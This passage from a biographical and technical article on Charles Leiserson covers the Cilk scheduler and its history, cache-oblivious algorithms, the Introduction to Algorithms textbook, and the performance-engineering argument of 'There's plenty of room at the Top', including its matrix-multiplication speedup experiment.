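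Their compiler therefore produced two versions of every function. The fast version was nearly ordinary C, and its `sync` statements took no time, because a function that no other processor has stolen has no spawned calls still running. The slow version did the full parallel bookkeeping, and a processor used it only after a steal.

They applied the same principle to the queue. A thief always takes a lock, but the owner first moves a marker at the tail and takes the lock only if a thief has moved the marker at the head past it. On a Sun processor of the time, this made the Fibonacci program about 25 percent faster than locking at every step, but on an Intel Pentium Pro the gain was only about 5 percent.

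A spawn took between two and six times as long as a C function call, depending on the machine. On a Sun machine the ratio was 3.63, measured with the Fibonacci program. Frigo and colleagues ran twelve programs on a Sun server with eight processors. Fibonacci ran only 2.2 times as fast as its serial C version, while the other eleven ran between 5.0 and 8.0 times as fast as theirs. The table compares the measured times for six of them with the simple estimate T₁/8 + T∞.

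| Program | Work (s) | Span (s) | Estimate for 8 processors (s) | Measured (s) | Speedup over serial C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci, n = 35 | 12.77 | 0.0005 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.2 |
| Barnes–Hut (gravity simulation) | 124 | 0.15 | 15.7 | 16.5 | 7.4 |
| LU-decomposition | 155.8 | 0.42 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| Strassen's matrix multiplication | 20.2 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 3.54 | 5.6 |
| Sorting 4.1 million items | 5.4 | 0.0049 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 5.0 |
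| Fourier transform | 4.3 | 0.0020 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 6.0 |

The estimate is good for the first three programs and too optimistic for the last two. This is probably because the model leaves out the time processors spend waiting for data from memory, and sorting and Fourier transforms move a lot of data for each calculation.

In 2008 the ACM's programming-languages group named this the most influential paper of its 1998 PLDI conference, according to MIT's personnel record.

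### Chess as a test

Chess programs were a harder test for Cilk because nobody knows in advance which lines of play will take long to search, and a good reply found in one line can make searching others pointless. Cilk-5 had an `abort` statement to stop searches that had become pointless. Cilk grew partly out of software written for one of the group's chess programs.

The group's chess program StarTech came third in the ACM's international computer championship in 1993, as did its successor ★Socrates in 1994. In 1995 ★Socrates, by then written in the first version of Cilk, came second among 24 entrants at the computer chess world championship. It ran on an Intel Paragon with 1,824 nodes, and Frigo and colleagues reported that its speed still grew in proportion to the number of processors. A third program, Cilkchess, won the Dutch Open in 1996 and came second in the next two years. Tournament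 places depend on chess knowledge and hardware as well as scheduling, so the speedup on the Paragon is better evidence for Cilk.

### From Cilk Arts to OpenCilk

In 2006 Leiserson and Matteo Frigo founded Cilk Arts to sell the technology, which they licensed from MIT. Ordinary computers had begun to include several processor cores, but most programs used only one. Frigo, in *Multithreaded Programming in Cilk*, told potential customers that average programmers could learn the system in days and would not have to redesign their applications. The product, Cilk++, extended C++ instead of C and came with a tool for detecting races, which are bugs in which two parallel tasks use the same data, at least one changes it, and the result depends on which task reaches it first.

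Intel bought the company in the summer of 2009 for an undisclosed price. Halfhill (2009), in *Summer Shopping Spree*, warned that Intel already had a confusing number of tools for parallel programming. One was Threading Building Blocks (TBB), a C++ library that did some of the same things as Cilk++ and was more portable, because Cilk++ needed a modified compiler.

Intel turned Cilk++ into Cilk Plus and added it to its own compiler and to GCC, the main free compiler for C and C++. Leiserson stayed on as a consultant until 2013. Intel deprecated Cilk Plus in the 2018 release of its development tools, without giving a reason in the notice. It promised to keep Cilk Plus for two more years and advised users to move to TBB or to OpenMP, an industry standard for marking parallel code.

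GCC developer Pinski (2017) was blunter, writing in *Cilkplus performance regression on ARM* that nobody was using Cilk Plus and that Intel had added it to GCC and "then disappeared". Pinski must have been exaggerating about the lack of users, since he was answering one who had complained about its speed. The claim about Intel is easier to believe. On Intel's own forum, another user had reported that `cilk_spawn` failed with some C++ types and called this a "total show stopper". Intel postponed the fix from GCC 6 to GCC 7, the release that deprecated Cilk Plus. In November 2017 an Intel engineer submitted the patch that removed it from GCC 8. The patch deleted about 82,000 lines of code, according to Phoronix's *Bye Bye Cilk Plus*.

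Meanwhile, researchers at MIT had returned to working on the compiler. Compilers traditionally turned parallel keywords into calls to the runtime system at an early stage, and later stages could not optimize the code across those calls. Suppose a loop divides every entry of a list by the list's total. If the loop is serial, a compiler can often detect that the total never changes and compute it once, but if the loop is parallel, a traditional compiler may recompute it for every entry. Tapir, which Tao Schardl, William Moses and Leiserson presented in 2017, adds parallelism to the internal language of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. According to OpenCilk's overview, LLVM's existing optimizations then work on parallel code with only minor changes. The Tapir paper won the best-paper award at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming.

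*Brief announcement* (Schardl, Lee and Leiserson, 2018) then introduced Open Cilk, an open-source version built on Tapir. For a given program and input, its race detector, Cilksan, either finds a race or certifies that none can occur under any schedule. Another tool measures work and span. In *OpenCilk*, Schardl and Lee (2023) compared the system with other runtimes on 15 programs. It was on average 4 to 26 percent faster on one core and 10 to 120 percent faster on 48 cores, depending on the other runtime. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that poor performance was not what held Cilk back.

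Schardl (2025) announced OpenCilk 3.0 in May 2025. It supports Cilk's keywords in popular code editors and has experimental support for Android. It was still the newest release on OpenCilk's news page in April 2026.

### Why the method spread further than the language

Cilk was never widely adopted, probably mainly because it needs a special compiler. A company that writes its product in Cilk depends on someone maintaining that compiler for as long as the product lasts, whereas a library works with whatever compiler the company already has. That maintenance can end, as it did when Intel dropped Cilk Plus. Intel also owned the competing library and supported OpenMP, so it could do this and still offer its customers alternatives.

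Work stealing needs no new keywords, so other developers could adopt Cilk's scheduler without its language. An Intel blog post, reprinted in insideHPC's *Intel now has Cilk inside* (2009), acknowledged that the MIT research had inspired TBB. Java's fork/join framework, Microsoft's Task Parallel Library and Rust's Rayon library also use work stealing. These systems usually lack some of what Cilk's compiler made possible, such as spawns with very little overhead and the serial elision. OpenCilk is now aimed mainly at researchers and teachers, according to Hoppe's *How to parallelize your own language using OpenCilk components* (2021).

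The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society gave Leiserson the 2014 Ken Kennedy Award for his "enduring influence on parallel computing systems and their ...". That description fits the Cilk scheduler better than the Cilk language. He was elected to the National Academy of Engineering in 2016 and received SPAA's Parallel Computing Award in 2024.

### Cache-oblivious algorithms

A programmer can write a Cilk program without knowing how many processors it will run on. In 1999 Leiserson, Frigo, Harald Prokop and Sridhar Ramachandran did something similar for memory. Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, which is smaller and faster. When the data it needs are not in the cache, a cache miss occurs, and the processor must wait for a block of neighbouring data, called a cache line, to load.

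The usual way to multiply large matrices is to cut them into square blocks, choosing the block size so that three blocks (one from each factor and one from the result) just fit in the cache. This tunes the program to one machine, because the best block size depends on the cache. Most computers also have several levels of cache, each with its own best block size.

Frigo, Leiserson and colleagues, in *Cache-Oblivious Algorithms*, used recursion instead. Divide each n × n matrix into quarters. Each quarter of the result is the sum of two smaller products, for example

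C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁,

so the whole multiplication becomes eight multiplications of half the size. The program divides each of these in the same way, down to single numbers. At some point the pieces become small enough for three of them to fit in the cache, and from there on the processor finds everything it needs in the cache. The program never has to know when that happens.

A cache that holds 30,000 numbers has room for three 100 × 100 pieces of a matrix. If the matrices being multiplied have 6,400 rows and columns, six halvings reduce the problem to 64³ = 262,144 products of pieces that size. Each product loads at most 30,000 numbers, so the total is at most about 7.9 billion. If the processor instead fetched both factors from main memory for every multiplication of two numbers, it would load about 524 billion, some 67 times as many. On a machine whose cache holds 120,000 numbers, 200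 × 200 pieces fit, and the same code produces half the traffic. A program with its block size fixed at 100 would gain nothing from the larger cache until somebody retuned it.

When the matrices are large, the number of cache misses in both methods is proportional to n³/(L√Z), where Z is how many numbers the cache holds and L is how many each line holds. Jia-Wei Hong and Kung, Leiserson's old adviser, had proved that no method using the standard n³ multiplications can do better by more than a constant factor. The recursive program does not specify a cache size, so the result applies to every level of cache at once. The 1999 paper gave similar algorithms for matrix transposition, Fourier transforms and sorting.

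The analysis assumes an ideal cache, which always discards the line that the program will not need for the longest time. Real caches cannot do this because it requires knowing the program's future memory accesses, but Frigo and colleagues proved that the result still holds if the cache discards the least recently used line. They also assumed that the cache has many more lines than there are numbers in a line, which is usually true.

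MIT's biography credits Leiserson with introducing the idea of cache-oblivious algorithms, but Brodal, in *Cache-Oblivious Algorithms and Data Structures*, credits all four researchers with the term and the model. Prokop, who wrote a thesis on the subject under Leiserson, called most of the work in *Cache-Oblivious Algorithms* (1999) a team effort, but said it would not have happened without Leiserson's insight. In 2019, the paper received a Test of Time Award from FOCS, a leading conference on theoretical computer science.

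Tuned code can still be faster, because these guarantees leave out constant factors. A program that divided its matrices down to single numbers would spend most of its time on function calls. Programmers therefore stop dividing at a larger size, which they have to choose by experiment, and this brings back some of the tuning. Storing each small piece together in memory helps the cache, but Frigo and colleagues conceded that finding an entry in such a layout can be slow on ordinary processors.

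The best matrix libraries also fit their innermost loops to a particular processor's registers and vector instructions, which perform one operation on several numbers at once. The cache model does not cover this tuning. In the matrix-multiplication experiment that Leiserson and his co-authors published in *Science* in 2020, vector instructions added a large gain in speed to the one already achieved through recursion.

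## The textbook, the performance course and computing after Moore's law

### From lecture notes to a million copies

When Leiserson joined MIT in 1981, he wanted to teach its algorithms course, 6.046, but more senior colleagues had priority. He first taught it in the autumn of 1985, according to MIT's personnel record. He inherited lecture notes from his predecessors, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, who had the office next to his.

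Several good books on algorithms existed by then. In *The Millionth Algorithm*, an interview with his department, MIT EECS, Leiserson said that they had influenced him, but that they sometimes relied on higher mathematics and he often found the explanations baffling. Some of the published proofs turned out to be wrong. He wanted to reason from fundamentals in a book for students who knew algebra but no calculus, so the first edition began with the mathematics needed for the rest of the book.

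The core of the book was a set of lecture notes that Thomas Cormen, Leiserson's graduate student and teaching assistant, took and then reworked. Leiserson suggested turning them into a textbook, and the two asked Rivest to join. Leiserson expected the job to take two years, but it took three and a half. One author drafted a chapter, the second edited and reorganized it, and the third worked on the result. Leiserson ranked Rivest first of the three in technical ability, Cormen first in writing, and himself second in both. The names on the cover are in alphabetical order, as is usual in theoretical computer science.

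*Introduction to Algorithms* came out in 1990, and the Association of American Publishers named it that year's best professional and scholarly book in computer science. Clifford Stein became the fourth author with the second edition in 2001. A third edition followed in 2009 and a fourth in April 2022. In MIT EECS's *Anatomy of a bestseller*, Cormen said the fourth edition's new material included chapters on machine learning and on bipartite matching, the problem of pairing members of two groups.

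MIT Press celebrated the 500,000th copy in August 2011, and sales had passed one million by early 2022, so the second half-million took about half as long as the first. Readership is presumably larger than sales. MIT News reported that at the 2011 party Rivest recalled a student asking him for the best place to download a PDF of his book. According to Dartmouth's *The Algorithm for Publishing Success* (2022), the book has also been a clue on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and appeared in a Chinese soap opera.

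Students who dislike the book usually complain that it is too long, too full of proofs, and written in pseudocode, an informal notation that no computer can run. The authors addressed the last complaint by publishing Python versions of nearly all the algorithms in the fourth edition. They can do less about the length. Cormen said they now have to cut old material to make room for new, or the book would end up as a cube. The book does without calculus but still isn't easy, and a reader who only wants a working sorting routine has to get through a good deal of proof first.

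The IEEE Computer Society gave Leiserson its Taylor L. Booth Education Award in 2014 for the textbook and for his courses on algorithms and parallel programming. MIT had made him a Margaret MacVicar Faculty Fellow in 2007, an honour that MIT FutureTech's *Charles Leiserson* calls the institute's highest recognition for undergraduate teaching. Videos of his algorithms lectures, made for an alliance between MIT and universities in Singapore, are free online.

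### Multicore chips and a course on fast code

The textbook compares algorithms mainly by how their running time grows with the size of the problem. It mostly ignores constant factors, such as whether a program takes one second or fifty. For a long time programmers could ignore them too, because faster computers soon made up for slow programs.

In his 2018 lecture *Introduction and Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson explained why clock rates stopped rising. Between 1977 and 2004, the clock rate of similarly priced Apple computers rose from 1 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz. Each generation of smaller transistors needed less power, so manufacturers could run them faster without overheating the chip. This effect, called Dennard scaling, is distinct from Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors. Dennard scaling failed around 2004 because transistors leak some current even when idle,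 and by then the leakage had become too large to ignore. Clock rates have stayed between about 2 and 4 gigahertz since.

Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. A program written for one core gained little from the others, so anyone who wanted the extra speed had to write parallel code, which hardly anyone in the industry had done.

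Leiserson first taught Performance Engineering of Software Systems in the autumn of 2008. Performance engineering means rewriting software so that it runs faster or uses fewer resources while computing the same result. He has taught the course almost every autumn since, lately under the number 6.106. In the 2018 lecture he said programmers need the subject because of the arrival of multicore chips. The idea for the course may well have come from his work at Cilk Arts, a company he had founded two years earlier to sell parallel programming tools, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

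He told the students that performance is a currency. Few people want speed for its own sake, but they trade it for other things, such as security or code that is easy to write. He showed that mentions of performance in the bug reports of open-source projects began to rise after 2004, though less clearly in some projects than in others, and offered this as evidence that demand for performance had grown.

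By 2016 the argument had moved from multicore chips to the end of Moore's law. In *Performance engineering of multicore software*, a doctoral thesis written under Leiserson, Schardl (2016) cited expert predictions that the law could end in as little as five years. Schardl argued that even average programmers would then have to write fast code and would need much better tools to do it.

### Room at the Top

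Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) set out the full case in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, published in *Science* in June 2020. Leiserson's co-authors were Neil Thompson, Joel Emer, Bradley Kuszmaul, Butler Lampson, Daniel Sanchez and Tao Schardl, all at MIT. Conte (2020), in *SCIENCE Article on Driving Computer Performance After Moore's Law*, explained the title as a play on "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", Richard Feynman's 1959 talk about miniaturization. In the *Science* article, the "Bottom" is the physics and manufacture of chips, and the "Top" is software, algorithms and hardware architecture.

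"There's Plenty of Room at the Top" argued that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller. Quantum computers, carbon nanotubes and optical chips might replace them, but nobody knows when. Until then, most further speed has to come from better software, algorithms and hardware architecture.

In software, the main opportunity is to remove waste that ever-faster hardware allowed to build up. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a programmer who needs a program to recognize a spoken yes or no. The quick way is to take a program that recognizes a large vocabulary and restrict its answers. If each such shortcut is 80 percent as efficient as a custom solution, a system that stacks twenty of them has an efficiency of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent, and runs nearly 90 times slower than it could. (The published figure is rounded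 to 100.) Software also wastes hardware when it uses only one of many cores.

A better algorithm can save far more than that, because the saving grows with the size of the problem. Sorting a million items takes a trillion steps with a method that needs n² steps, but about 20 million with one that needs n log n, or 50,000 times fewer. Leiserson and his coauthors recommended looking for algorithms in new problem areas, improving how algorithms scale to large inputs, and fitting them to modern hardware.

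Hardware streamlining means doing the same job with fewer transistors. A designer can replace a complex core with a simpler one and use the space saved for more cores, or build a chip for one kind of work, such as a graphics processor. Schardl said specialized hardware can run some applications tens to hundreds of times faster. In this part of the argument, Leiserson returned to the special-purpose machines he had favoured in the 1970s.

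Leiserson and his co-authors wrote that gains from the Top will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", and so less dependable than Moore's law, which sped up nearly every program at regular intervals. They also expected returns to diminish as engineers use up the easy improvements. They saw the best prospects in big system components, such as a large piece of software or a processor, that one organization controls. The owner can redesign the inside of a component without anyone else's permission, and recovers the cost through everything that runs on it. Thompson pointed to Google and Amazon, whose data centres are so large that saving a small percentage is worth a lot of money.

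### From seven hours to half a second

The article's best-known evidence is an experiment that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The first version, a few lines of Python, took about seven hours. The last took under half a second, 62,806 times as fast, according to Mytton in *Paper notes*. Leiserson's course uses the same experiment, with slightly different timings and more of the intermediate steps. The table gives the course's figures from Schardl (2023), *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*.

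| Version | Time (s) | Gain over previous row | Gain over Python | Share of machine's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | – | 1 | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 177.68 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization on | 54.63 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
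| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

Every version does about 137 billion multiplications and additions. The machine had 18 cores and could in theory do 836 billion a second, so the Python program used less than a thousandth of one percent of the machine's capacity.

Python is slow because an interpreter reads and decodes each statement every time the statement runs. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Java is in between, since it interprets the program at first and compiles the parts that run often.

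The program consists of three nested loops, which can be put in any order without changing the answer. In the original order, the innermost loop runs down a column of the second matrix, but the computer stores matrices row by row, so each number the processor needs is in a different block of memory. The processor loads eight numbers at a time but uses only one. With a better order it uses all eight, and the best order was 18 times as fast as the worst.

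Running the outermost loop in parallel with Cilk made the program 18 times faster on 18 cores, the best possible result. Leiserson warned the class that most code is harder to parallelize than this loop.

The next step, divide-and-conquer, is the cache-oblivious method, which computes the result in square blocks instead of rows. Computing one row of 4,096 numbers takes nearly 17 million memory accesses, while a 64 × 64 block, which has the same number of entries, takes about 528,000. When Leiserson let the program divide the matrices down to single numbers, the function calls raised the running time to 93 seconds. Stopping at 32 × 32 blocks cut it to 1.30 seconds.

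Vector instructions supplied the rest. The final program was slightly faster than Intel's own mathematics library, which took 0.41 seconds.

Parallel computing, the subject of most of Leiserson's career, accounts for a factor of 18 here, counting only the use of several cores. Everything else accounts for a factor of nearly 3,000. Some of that comes from the choice of language, but much comes from details that a programmer can see only by knowing the machine.

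### Is the experiment typical?

Leiserson told his students that they generally would not see gains of this size. Matrix multiplication is very regular and uses each number in the two matrices 4,096 times, so managing the cache well can speed it up greatly. Sorting, for example, reuses its data much less.

Starting from Python also inflates the result, because in practice a Python programmer would call a library such as Intel's and get almost the whole gain in one line. John Hennessy and David Patterson showed a similar comparison on a slide in their Turing Award lecture in 2018. It was probably an early form of the same experiment, since MIT's *Short biography* of Schardl says that two Turing lectures featured the work. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from the developers of PyPy, a faster version of Python, objected that Python was "completely unsuited for" this problem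 and would give exaggerated results.

Leiserson replies that somebody had to write the library, and that sometimes no library does what a programmer needs. Both points are fair, but the second is the one that matters for ordinary software, and one calculation cannot settle it. To learn how much the average program could gain, researchers would have to measure how much faster engineers could make a broad sample of programs, and how much work that would take.

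Schardl's 2023 slides give a more useful test because they repeat the experiment on a newer machine, with 48 cores and 5.5 times the peak speed. The unchanged divide-and-conquer program took 1.09 seconds instead of 1.30. Almost all the new capacity went unused, as one would expect from the *Science* article. Schardl then rewrote the innermost part by hand, keeping small pieces of the result in the processor's registers, and cut the time to 0.052 seconds.

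The same slides show that whether code beats a good library can depend on how the test is run. Intel's library was slow only the first time a program called it. On later calls it took about 0.30 seconds on the old machine, faster than the course's best version. On the new machine, Schardl's code was faster than the library when it used all 48 cores but slower when it used 24.

### Do optimal algorithms leave any room?

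For some problems the best possible algorithm already exists. Sorting by comparing items takes at least about n log n comparisons, so an improvement like the one from n² to n log n cannot happen again. This limits the gains available from the Top and is one reason to expect diminishing returns.

Progress can continue because the limits usually count only one kind of step. Every version in the matrix experiment did the same number of multiplications, and the gains came from moving data less and using more of the hardware. Much better algorithms may also exist for problems that nobody has studied closely.

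Mytton raised a more practical doubt, asking how many published algorithms reach the applications that most programmers write. Probably few do directly. Algorithms are more likely to reach those applications through databases, compilers and operating systems, the kind of big components that "There's Plenty of Room at the Top" discusses.

### Have chips slowed down?

Dan Reed, chair of the US National Science Board, said in 2023 that getting more performance now "means putting more Euros in the slot" (Peckham, 2023, *ISC Keynote*). O'Connor (2025), a researcher at the chip designer NVIDIA, likewise said in the talk *Supercomputing after Device Scaling Stops* that Moore's law and Dennard scaling no longer offer an easy path to better supercomputers. Energy use and data movement now limit performance.

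Neither of them said that chips had stopped improving, and Schardl's two machines suggest that they had not. The newer one was faster because it had 2.7 times as many cores and each core could do twice as many operations per clock cycle. Its clock rate was only 3 percent higher. Hardware has kept getting faster, but at rising cost and in ways that programs must be rewritten to use. This supports the recommendations in the *Science* article more than it supports the later, unqualified statement by Leiserson and others that Moore's law has ended.

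### Work since 2020

Leiserson has since spent much of his time urging others to act on the argument. He and two of his co-authors wrote in IEEE Spectrum that performance engineering would be the most practical route for most companies but riskier than waiting for new chips, because a company may have to pay for months of programming before it learns what it has gained. They also noted a shortage of people trained to do the work.

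He returned to the shortage in a white paper with William Gropp, Randal Burns, Brian LaMacchia and Michela Taufer, which the Computing Research Association released on 16 January 2025 (Gill, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT white paper recommends U.S. focus on software performance engineering*, they called for new university courses, better programming tools and substantial government funding to match the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidizes chip manufacture. Leiserson argued that the country would otherwise be paying for fast chips that nobody could program well. He added that without immediate investment the benefits of "an economically strong and free society" were at risk, which is a large consequence to attribute to slow code. He has an interest in the outcome, since he teaches the subject and directs OpenCilk.

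In a keynote at the parallel programming conference PPoPP on 3 March 2025, Leiserson proposed that the conference keep its acronym but have it stand for "Principles and Practice of Performance Programming". The keynote's abstract, *Setting a Course for Post-Moore Software Performance* (2025), treats parallel computing as one technique among many, such as caching, better algorithms and vector instructions. In 2024, he and several colleagues presented Speedcode, a system of coding exercises for teaching performance engineering.

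His own research is now called Fast AI. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Charles E. Leiserson* describes a major project with IBM on machine learning for graphs, whose uses include detecting money laundering. In that case, the points of the graph are accounts and the lines between them are payments, and suspicious behaviour may show only in the pattern of payments among many accounts. In 2022 his group published a faster way to train neural networks on these graphs, which can be enormous. The method improves how the system samples the graph, and it prepares the next batch of data while the processors are busy with the current one. A 2024 paper applied graph learning to money laundering in cryptocurrency.

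Leiserson's role as faculty director of the Air Force's AI Accelerator at MIT is more about administration than research, but the two overlap. In 2022 the programme gave Schardl its Scientific Excellence Award for work on OpenCilk.

AI systems have begun to do performance engineering. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the system had found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training its Gemini models, which made the operation 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent. The task suits AlphaEvolve because a computer can check a program's speed and correctness. A 1 percent saving matters only for something as large as Gemini, which fits what Leiserson and his co-authors wrote about big components. But their worry about the shortage of skilled engineers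 looks less serious if machines can do more of the tuning.
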